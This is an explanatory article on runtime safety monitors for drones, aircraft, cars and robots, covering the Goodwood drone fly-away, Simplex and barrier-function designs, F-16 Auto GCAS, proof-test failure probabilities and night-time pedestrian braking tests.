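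Safeguard has its own computer and position sources. The early prototype combined GPS with a network of ground transmitters. The version that Geuther and colleagues tested had two GPS sources, which jamming could disrupt together. But if either source failed, or the two disagreed too much, Safeguard signalled for the flight to be terminated. A fault would therefore bring the drone down near where it was, but this would sometimes destroy a healthy drone.

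Safeguard sends its warning signal to the autopilot and its termination signal to a separate device. In the 2020 tests, that device was a small explosive cutter that severed the motors' power wire. The cutter needs an electric current to fire, so a flat battery would disable it, and NASA's engineers added a light to show before launch that Safeguard was ready. The whole campaign of 48 flights and four hours in the air was enough to find basic mistakes, but far too short to measure a failure rate of one in thousands of hours.

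European rules make independence a requirement. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for authorising flights too risky for the basic drone rules. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopts SORA version 2.5, which aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. One of SORA's ten steps sets a containment level, which depends partly on the drone, the population density nearby and whether crowds gather outdoors within 1 km.

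The UK has its own version of SORA, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *COR* sets out the levels. The operational volume is the space in which the operator plans to fly, including room for contingency manoeuvres. The ground risk buffer is the area around it where a drone that has left the volume should come down.

| Containment level | Leaving the operational volume | Leaving the ground risk buffer |
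|---|---|---|
| Low | No probable single failure may cause it, or it must happen less than once in 1,000 flight hours | No separate requirement |
| Medium | Same as low | No single failure may cause it |
| High | No remote single failure may cause it, or it must happen less than once in 10,000 flight hours | No single failure may cause it |

A "remote" failure is unlikely in the life of a single drone but likely to occur several times across a fleet. At every level, the process of ending the flight must start immediately when the drone leaves the operational volume.

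The single-failure rule for the buffer excludes designs that rely only on a geofence inside the autopilot. Accepted solutions include an independent termination system, an independent backup flight controller, a tether, and a fail-safe health monitor. EASA's *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511* (2021) contains the same rule. The CAA classes termination as an emergency measure rather than a contingency measure because it is meant to confine the crash, not to save the drone. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, accepted the technical requirements for enhanced containment but argued that an earlier version of SORA imposed them on some flights that were not risky enough to justify them.

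SORA's rule of thumb sets the buffer's width equal to the maximum height of the operational volume. For the example drone, this is 30 m, which is enough at 5 m/s (23.9 m needed) but not at 10 m/s (38.7 m). A parachute softens the impact but can carry the drone farther. A drone descending from 30 m at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind drifts 48 m. The CAA warns that the rule may be inadequate for drones with parachutes or fixed wings. At the medium and high levels, the operator must account for the weather and the drone's behaviour after termination.

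### The fly-away at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda Racing flew a 95 kg remotely piloted quadcopter in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. According to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the drone levelled off without a command about 65 seconds after take-off. The pilot told the colleague in charge of the kill switch, who tried it without effect.

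The drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 ft, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 m from occupied houses and 875 m from its take-off point. Nobody was hurt. It hit the ground with about 24,800 J of energy, some 300 times the 80 J threshold at which European rules for the lowest-risk category prohibit deliberate flight over uninvolved people.

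The drone had no satellite positioning, so it could not return home or use a geofence. When it lost the pilot's signal, it levelled itself and kept the last throttle setting. It had been climbing, so it continued to climb, initially at about 2,000 ft a minute. Alauda wrote in its safety documents that the drone would "lose altitude gradually and crash land" without input from the pilot, but did not mention that this would happen only after the battery ran down.

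The kill switch cut power to the flight controller by opening a relay. If the switch lost its own power or its radio signal, the relay stayed closed and the drone flew on. Nash's stop button of 1894 had the same weakness. The radio link was one-way, so the crew could not check in flight whether it still worked. The crew had tested the switch before take-off but had not surveyed its signal across the display area.

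Alauda chose this wiring so that a faulty kill switch would not bring down a working drone. The AAIB considered the opposite wiring more acceptable, because a fall into the cleared display area was less dangerous than a fly-away. It also thought the drone should have cut its own power as soon as it lost the pilot's signal. That rule is persuasive for a heavy machine over an empty airfield, but over a crowd it could turn a brief loss of signal into a fatal accident.

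The investigators could not establish why the systems failed. Radio interference or a fault in the onboard controls probably caused the loss of the pilot's link. The transmitter ran at 10 mW, a hundredth of the power Alauda had used in Australia. The kill switch had its own frequency and battery, but its circuit board was in the same box as the flight controller. That box came from a second drone that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected it in detail. One knock could have damaged both systems, although the AAIB did not find that it had. After the crash, investigators found the kill switch's relay and a power lead loose, and the switch worked every time once they reattached them.

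Even a working kill switch might have acted too late. The display area had a 45 m safety buffer on the side facing the guests. From the maximum height of 20 m, the drone would take 2.02 s to fall, and at the permitted 11 m/s it would travel 22 m in that time. That left 2.1 s of flight within the buffer for the pilot to recognise the problem and tell the colleague, who then had to type a command into a laptop. Alauda's written procedure was slower, since the pilot had to try to reconnect before calling "kill" over the radio. During the display the drone reached 25 m/s. At that speed it would have travelled 50 m as it fell, beyond the buffer, even if the power had gone off instantly.

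The CAA had recognised that the drone relied on its kill switch, so it limited the speed, height and area of the flight. But it approved the flight the day before without inspecting the drone, which had no speed display to help the pilot keep to the speed limit. The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including that the CAA set a minimum standard for drone safety systems and inspect unfamiliar drones before authorising them.

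### DJI's warnings and the FAA's Part 108

Manufacturers have largely decided how strict the geofences on consumer drones are. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, used to warn pilots near a restricted zone and restrict the flight if they continued, according to MathWorks' *NASA’s new technology paralyzes drones that enter restricted areas*. In January 2025, DJI replaced the enforced zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

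DJI argued that the law makes the operator responsible and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require geofencing. It also pointed to Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, as a tool for enforcing the rules. Enforced zones had delayed operators who had permission to fly, including public safety agencies. DJI had already made the same change in several European countries.

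Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, warned that the change could have a large effect on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. The criticism was sharper because a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles only days earlier. Schulman's objection is strong because Remote ID can help the police find a pilot but does not stop a drone, and a warning does nothing if the pilot ignores it. Enforced zones produced false alarms for authorised pilots, but a quicker way to unlock them would have solved much of that problem while still stopping careless pilots.

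The FAA has moved towards more automation for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Its Part 108 proposal of August 2025 would allow these flights routinely below 400 ft, with drones weighing up to 1,320 lb (599 kg). The drones would largely fly themselves while people supervised through simplified controls instead of steering, which would also make it easier for one person to oversee several drones. A presidential order of June 2025 had called for a final rule within 240 days, or by early February 2026. A final rule could change the proposed weight limit and division of work between people and software.

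## Runtime assurance: a simple monitor over a complex controller

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor can take control from a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify. NASA's Safeguard, for example, can cut a drone's power whatever the autopilot is doing. The complex controller may be a neural network, a commercial autopilot whose source code is unavailable, or a human pilot. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still infeasible, so engineers verify the simpler parts around the network.

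### The Simplex design

The classic arrangement is the Simplex architecture. As Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recount in *ASTM F3269*, the name dates from 1998, and in 2001 Lui Sha described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The design has four parts: the untrusted controller, a monitor, a switch and a recovery controller. At every check, usually several times a second, they work in this order:

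1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate at 2 m/s²".
2. The monitor predicts every state the machine could reach under that command before the next check.
3. The monitor tests whether the recovery controller could keep the machine safe from each of those states.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the motors. If not, the recovery controller takes over immediately.

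The monitor must therefore switch to the recovery controller while that controller can still keep the system safe from every state reachable before the next check. Let S be the set of states from which the recovery controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, and let R(x, u) be the set of states reachable from state x under command u before the next check. The monitor allows u only if R(x, u) lies entirely within S.

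S is a safety envelope, so it excludes states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph.

Engineers can calculate S in advance and store it as a formula, which makes each check fast, but for complicated machines the calculation may be intractable or the result far too cautious. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the recovery at every check to see whether it ends safely. The simulation must end in a condition the machine can stay in, which is standstill for a car and may be circling in clear air for a fixed-wing aircraft.

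The monitor does not need to model how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain a neural-network controller every week without verifying the monitor again. This is much of the design's commercial appeal.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is 2.70 m from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. A faulty controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s². The monitor checks ten times a second, and the recovery controller brakes at 4 m/s² with no delay. Stopping from speed v takes v²/8 metres, so S contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/8.

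| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed now | 2.70 m, 4.0 m/s | 2.29 m, 4.2 m/s |
| Predicted at the next check | 2.29 m, 4.2 m/s | 1.86 m, 4.4 m/s |
| Braking distance from there | 2.21 m | 2.42 m |
| Decision | Allow the command | Switch to braking |

The vehicle starts braking 2.29 m from the wall and stops about 8 cm short of it. At the second check, a monitor that tested only the current state would have let the vehicle accelerate for another tenth of a second, because the braking distance of 2.21 m was still less than the 2.29 m available. The vehicle would then have hit the wall at 2.1 m/s.

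A monitor that checks less often has to switch earlier. At 4 m/s with the same faulty command, it has to switch when the wall is 2.6 m away if it checks every 0.1 s, but 5.4 m away if it checks every 0.5 s.

The designer also has to decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as its command passes the check, the vehicle in the example brakes almost to a standstill and then moves towards the wall in small jerks, alternating between acceleration and full braking. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out machinery and upsets passengers. A latched design prevents it by leaving the recovery controller in charge until a further condition is met, such as a complete stop or a person's permission to continue.

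### Changing a command instead of replacing it

A filter, the main alternative to a switch, changes the untrusted controller's command as little as safety requires. At each step it looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. The usual test for whether a command is permitted is the control barrier condition:

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here h is again the margin to the edge of the envelope, and ḣ is the rate at which it changes under command u. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition therefore limits how fast the margin can shrink. The limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, and at the edge the margin cannot shrink at all. If there is always a command the machine can carry out that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

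For the vehicle, h is the distance to the wall minus v²/8. With α(h) = 2h, the condition limits the acceleration to 4 × (2h/v − 1). The table compares the filter with the switch when the vehicle is moving at 4 m/s and the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Filter's command | Switch's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 | +2 m/s² |
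| 3 m | 1 m | −2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

The filter intervenes sooner but more gently. Doubling α to 4h would keep it from changing the command until the wall was 3.5 m away, but its response would then be more abrupt.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists smoothness as a main advantage of filters, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a drawback. Both may be right, because the theory that predicts smoothness assumes continuous time, but real filters work in discrete steps. Filters also need more computing, and a backup for when no command satisfies the condition. They are a good choice when it is important to stay close to the original command. The Robotarium, a laboratory that runs outsiders' code on a swarm of small robots, uses a filter to prevent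 collisions while changing each experiment as little as possible.

### Storing a plan that has already passed

The original Simplex design needs a recovery controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for many machines nobody can produce one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each recovery plan while the machine is running.

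At every step, an unverified recovery planner proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the untrusted controller's next command. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout and ends in a condition that stays safe, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the calculation takes too long, the machine continues with the plan stored earlier.

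The safety proof uses induction, like the one for the safe gap between cars. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has one. The controller and the planner can both be wrong at every step without causing a collision, but the machine would then only follow its first plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. The recovery planner used neural networks built to keep two aircraft apart. When three aircraft flew using the networks alone, two of them passed within 175 ft of each other. Adding the monitor, which required 1,500 ft of separation, increased the closest approach to 1,602 ft. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the closest approach was 5,342 ft with the networks alone and 1,600 ft with the monitor, so the monitor also prevented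 unnecessary detours.

With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 ft, half a foot above the 1,500 ft limit. That margin is meaningful only because the monitor predicted each flight with the same model that simulated it. A real aircraft would deviate from the prediction by far more than half a foot, although the limit is well above the 500 ft that counts as a near collision.

### What the aviation guidance requires

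ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) makes the design an industry standard. ASTM wrote it for drones, but it may also apply to crewed aircraft. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses it, and lets a person serve as either the complex function or the recovery function.

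According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, the draft's central rule was that every condition in which the complex function will operate must have a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must build it or prohibit operation in that condition. The trusted parts need the level of assurance normally required for the complex function's job, so the scheme reduces how much software needs that assurance but not the level required.

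NASA's guidance, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), requires engineers to verify that the recovery is safe from any viable state once the monitor detects a violation. Conditions that disable the complex function must not also disable the monitor or the recovery. European rules require the same independence for a drone's termination system.

The two documents differ on how much assurance a complex function needs when it has a monitor. ASTM's standard allows complex functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process, though it warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor design. Brat and Pai do not relax any of the assurance duties for the complex function. Their caution is justified because the accident rate depends on how often the controller needs recovery, as well as how often recovery fails. Suppose recovery fails once in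 1,000 uses. With the same monitor, a controller that needs recovery once in 1,000 hours would average one accident in a million hours, while one that needs it every hour would average one in 1,000 hours.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since autumn 2014. The pilot is the complex controller in this case. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

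In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, called "two recover" three times over the radio. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The instructor was paying close attention and recognised the danger early, but could not move the student's controls.

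The system's requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, to avoid interfering, and to prevent collisions. To do no harm, the system must not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when equipment it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. To avoid interfering, it must not activate during landing, and the pilot must be able to switch it off. Pilots can also select a smaller buffer for low flying, which gives less protection.

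This order makes sense because an F-16 is almost never about to crash, so at almost any moment an automatic intervention would be unnecessary and could do harm. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls the order critical to the system's acceptance.

The same concern explains why the system triggers so late. Its designers measured lateness by how long a recovery could still be delayed before it would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used their responses to set a criterion of 1.5 s: a recovery that starts with less time left is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 900 ft per second, roughly the average rate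 of descent in the 2016 dive, an aircraft loses 1,350 ft in 1.5 s.

A late trigger largely avoids the usual trade-off between false alarms and misses. By the time it fires, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the hazard is very probably real. But the recovery then has to work the first time. Brat and Pai suggest that a more safety-critical monitor may be allowed more false warnings, but the F-16 is an example of where that advice reaches its limit, because pilots who get too many can switch the system off.

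Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a monitor can rescue a machine whose controller has failed completely. It is weaker evidence for monitors over neural networks, because trained pilots rarely steer toward the ground, while a poor network might need rescuing many times a day.

### Experiments with learned controllers

In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues published a simulated driving test that gives a better idea of how a filter handles a network's mistakes. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, they attached a filter to TransFuser v6, a network that turns camera, lidar and radar data into driving commands. The filter applies five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the speed. The obstacle rule uses a version of the safe-gap formula for cars.

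The test had 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contained the same hazard on the same road, but one used objects and layouts familiar from training and the other used unfamiliar ones. The figures below cover three runs of each unfamiliar route.

| Unfamiliar routes | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
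| Hit a fixed obstacle | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

On familiar routes the filter slightly reduced the success rate, from 93.3% to 92.3%. This is the desired pattern, since the filter did little harm where the network drives well and helped more where it drives poorly. But the collision counts are small. If the percentages refer to 300 runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions only from 14 to 10. The success rates without the filter also came from a public leaderboard, so differences in how each team ran the test could explain some of the change.

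Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated highway driving with a faulty planner that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted zones or wasted fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving dangers detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the figure to 73%. In a smaller trial of a learned controller, with 36 runs per arrangement, the second monitor raised success from 28% to 75%.

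Tests on real machines are rarer. The study of context-dependent safe regions used a Simplex monitor that could switch from a controller trained to imitate examples to any of several recovery controllers. The robot had to follow a path, first in two kinds of simulation and then on physical hardware. The monitor kept it safe even when the researchers injected faults. Having several recovery controllers enlarges the region in which the learned controller can operate, because a state counts as safe if any one of them can recover from it.

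### Four premises

All these designs rest on one argument. Whatever the untrusted controller does, the machine stays safe if:

1. the state estimate is right, so the machine is where the monitor places it;
2. the model of motion is right, so the machine and everything around it move as predicted;
3. the recovery works from every state in which the monitor may call on it;
4. the specification names the hazard.

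The conclusion follows from the premises, so any failure must come from a false premise. The first premise is false when a sensor misses a pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by applying the Simplex idea to perception. The fourth is false when nobody wrote a rule for the danger, as with the skipped checkpoints. The other two depend on physics and engineering, and readers can test them against the examples above.

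### When the model of motion is wrong

The vehicle approaching the wall stopped with 8 cm to spare because it braked at exactly 4 m/s². If it brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs 2.94 m to stop from 4.2 m/s but has 2.29 m, so it hits the wall at about 2 m/s even though the monitor applied its rule correctly.

The standard remedy is to give the model a range instead of a single value, and to allow a command only if the recovery works throughout the range. If braking could be anywhere from 3 to 4 m/s², then at 4 m/s the monitor has to switch to the recovery 3.4 m from the wall instead of 2.6 m. The guarantee then holds for any braking within the range, but not on ice, which can reduce braking below 3 m/s².

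Uncertainty also grows with the length of the prediction. When Mehmood and colleagues allowed for small errors in the positions and speeds of seven simulated robots, the region each robot might occupy widened at every step, because a stored plan is not corrected along the way. The calculation took only about 2 milliseconds, but a long recovery produces a wide region, which forces the monitor to intervene early and often.

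Auto GCAS has an unusually easy version of this problem, since engineers know the F-16's flying qualities well and the terrain does not move. Even so, its late trigger leaves little room for error. In a 45° dive at 250 m/s, pulling out at 5 g uses about 450 m of height, ignoring the time needed to roll level and any change of speed. If the aircraft manages only 4.5 g, it needs about 60 m more, which is the height it loses in a third of a second of the dive. A car's monitor has to predict the motion of its own vehicle and also that of other drivers and pedestrians, whose behaviour is much harder to bound.

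A mathematical proof can also leave out the robot's motion. *Safe-ROS* proves that whenever its inspection robot's safety program registers an obstacle within 5 cm, the program will eventually register that the robot has stopped. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so a robot that stopped after hitting the obstacle would still satisfy the proven property. With a delay of 0.1 s and the brakes of the warehouse robot in the earlier example, a robot could stop within 5 cm only from speeds below about 0.27 m/s. The inspection robot did stop in every laboratory test, which is useful evidence separate from the proof.

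### When the recovery is not good enough

Tsai and Hariri looked at the 30 runs in which their better monitor still failed. The recovery, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, had activated in all 30. The monitor had detected the fault late or not at all in only nine. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30, and 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety. A better monitor would have made little difference in most of these runs, because the car needed a better recovery.

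Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found a similar limit. In one case, the network planned a route into the oncoming lane. The filter had no safe command to choose, so it stopped the car, and the test recorded a timeout instead of a collision. This kind of filter can block a bad path but has no way to plan a better one. On a real road, a car stopped facing oncoming traffic is not in a safe state.

Recoveries can also conflict, like the drone failsafes that PX4 ranks by severity. Another approach, which NASA researchers helped to develop, is to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even though climbing away from a hill may take the drone across its geofence. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the hill and the geofence, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

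Testing a recovery thoroughly is laborious because the tests have to start from the worst states the recovery can handle. It takes about 3,000 consecutive successful recoveries to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Simulation and flight tests together can plausibly supply that many for a single fixed manoeuvre, such as the F-16's roll and pull. A recovery for city traffic needs comparable evidence for each kind of situation in which it might have to take over.

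## Why monitors miss hazards they were built to catch

A tripwire can miss a hazard even when its rule covers that hazard and its limit is set correctly. A warehouse robot with a rule to stop for pallets may still drive into one because its stop circuit failed months earlier or because its sensor gets no usable signal from the pallet. If the monitor is a neural network, it may also misclassify an unfamiliar scene as a clear aisle.

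### Failures that nobody notices

If a scanner loses power, a well-designed robot stops and someone fixes the fault. But if the contacts in a stop relay weld together, there is no sign of trouble until the robot needs to stop. Safety engineers call this second kind of fault a dangerous undetected failure.

The way to find such a failure before an accident is to trigger the tripwire on purpose, in a proof test. Suppose these failures occur at a constant rate λ and the tests are τ hours apart. The probability that the device has failed is zero just after a test and climbs to about λτ just before the next one. Its average over the interval is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD):

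PFD = λτ / 2

With one failure per million hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0044. If a hazard arrives at a random moment, there is about a 1 in 230 chance that the device will not respond. Testing monthly instead cuts this to about 1 in 2,700.

An owner can learn little about the failure rate λ from one device. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a device with two failures per million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before failing one. A site with 25 such devices would expect a failed test about every two years.

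The formula suits tripwires that rarely have to act, such as a drone's termination system. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits it to functions needed at most once a year and at most twice per test interval. A warehouse robot may make several protective stops a day, so engineers rate its stop function by dangerous failures per hour. The standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL) by one measure or the other. ISO 13849, which covers machinery, uses the hourly rate to define performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest).

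| Integrity level | Failure on demand | Hours per dangerous failure | Nearest performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million | b or c |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million | d |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million | e |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion | none |

The device in the example, at 0.4%, falls in the SIL 2 range. The old rule required all industrial robots to meet level d with an architecture that tolerates a single fault, which in practice meant two channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with a controls maker published before the final standard, describes an alternative that might allow a single channel if the system meets SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours.

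For one robot, that limit means one dangerous failure in about 260 years of continuous running. KEBA also puts the number of industrial robots in use at almost 3.5 million. If all of them ran around the clock at exactly that limit, there would be about 1.5 dangerous failures an hour worldwide. Few would hurt anyone, since an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before someone finds the fault.

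All these figures assume that a proof test finds every hidden failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because creating the dangerous condition on purpose is often impractical or unsafe. A technician may block the robot's scanner with a white board and watch the motors stop, without learning whether the scanner still detects a dark trouser leg. The crew's test of the kill switch at Goodwood was partial in the same way.

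Partial tests miss some hidden failures, which accumulate until someone replaces the device. The trade article *Safety* gives the example of a device whose test finds only 70% of hidden failures. Over ten years in service, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1.6% instead of 0.4%, which lowers it from the safety integrity level (SIL) 2 range to SIL 1.

### How much a second channel helps

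One remedy is to add a second channel that can stop the machine on its own. If the two channels fail independently, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) falls to (λτ)²/3. The probability that both have failed grows with the square of the time since the last test, and the average of a square over the interval is a third of its final value. For the device in the example, the PFD becomes 1 in 39,000.

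Real channels share a power supply, a cabinet, a maintenance crew and often a manufacturer. The usual model assigns a fraction β of each channel's failures to common causes, which disable both at once. The PFD is then about

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

| Arrangement | Failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 230 |
| Two channels, no common causes | 1 in 39,000 |
| Two channels, β = 1% | 1 in 14,500 |
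| Two channels, β = 10% | 1 in 2,200 |
| Three channels, β = 10% | 1 in 2,300 |

With β at 10%, the second channel makes the system about ten times as reliable, not 170 times, and the third adds almost nothing, because further copies of the same device don't change the second term of the formula. Voting arrangements have the same limit. In a two-of-three example from Lundteigen and Rausand with the same failure rate, test interval and β, common causes account for about 87% of the PFD. To do better, designers have to lower β, for example by using sensors that work on different principles or by having different people maintain each one.

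The value of β is often a guess. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derived values for the petroleum industry from maintenance records at six oil and gas facilities. The records suggested higher values than many data sources give, so a designer who takes β from a handbook may well set it too low.

Repairs can also undo the benefit of having two channels. Suppose one channel fails its test, and the crew disconnects both for a month-long repair while the machine keeps running. Averaged over the years, this adds about 0.15 percentage points to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), more than 50 times the 1 in 39,000 that two independent channels would otherwise achieve. Disconnecting only the faulty channel avoids nearly all of that increase, and stopping the machine during the repair avoids it completely.

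### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

A monitor with no faults can still miss a person. Integrity and performance levels rate how reliably equipment does what its designers intended, so a buyer cannot tell from them whether the camera can pick out a pedestrian at night.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs from the 2023 model year at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. All three used cameras, and two also had radar. The researchers varied the street lighting (none, 10 lux or 20 lux, the level recommended for US crosswalks), the side from which the dummy crossed, and its clothing. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with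 reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers because people readily recognise the pattern of a walking body.

Overall, the cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The rate was 2% for the Subaru Forester, 84% for the Honda CR-V and 88% for the Mazda CX-5. The table shows how much the Mazda slowed before impact, on average, with its headlights on low beam.

| Dummy's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
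|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strips made the dummy easier for people to recognise, but the Mazda apparently could not recognise it with them on. The Honda never slowed when the dummy wore the strips or the jacket, although it did slow for plain black clothing under street lights. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a human shape. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

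The study covers only three cars and one speed. The 59% is an average over conditions the researchers chose, not an estimate for night driving in general. The study also did not establish whether real work clothing, with strips on bright fluorescent fabric, would cause the same problem.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested such clothing later that year for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Engineers drove four cars at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing at walking pace. At night they used low beams and no street lighting, and compared ordinary clothing with the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that US road workers wear. They also compared the results with 2019 tests of the same models. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy at night.

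| Car | 2019 test, ordinary clothing | 2025 test, ordinary clothing | 2025 test, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Night performance has clearly improved since 2019. High-visibility clothing raised the total slightly, even though the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five runs. In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy every time, whatever the dummy wore.

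Five night runs with each type of clothing are too few to rule out chance. If clothing made no difference to the Accord, all three of its responses would still have come in the ordinary-clothing runs about 8% of the time. The CR-V is a different model, but it also failed to respond to reflective clothing in the IIHS test, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla's monitor detected the hazard and sounded a warning in all five runs, but the tripwire for automatic braking never fired. The test driver released the accelerator after each warning, and drag from the car's regenerative braking was enough to avoid the dummy three times. In the other two runs, the car hit it at about 26 km/h.

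These misses occur where pedestrians most need protection. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), emergency braking for pedestrians cuts their crash rate by 27% overall. But Kidd and Spivey note that earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night, and about three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in darkness. They also suspect that the standard test dummies may encourage carmakers to design for one particular appearance. Varying the dummies' clothes would be an easy way to test this.

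### When unfamiliar input passes as normal

In the Uber and Cruise crashes, the sensors picked up the pedestrian but the software misread the data. Software trained on examples is prone to this when a scene differs from those examples, because a neural network produces an answer for any input and can assign high confidence to a wrong one.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch inputs unlike the data a system was trained on. The detector reduces each input to a set of numbers, which may be simple properties such as brightness or values from inside the network. It scores how far those numbers are from ones typical of familiar data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that a fixed share of familiar inputs, say 5%, causes a false alarm. The key measure is then the share of real failures the detector misses because they score below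 the threshold.

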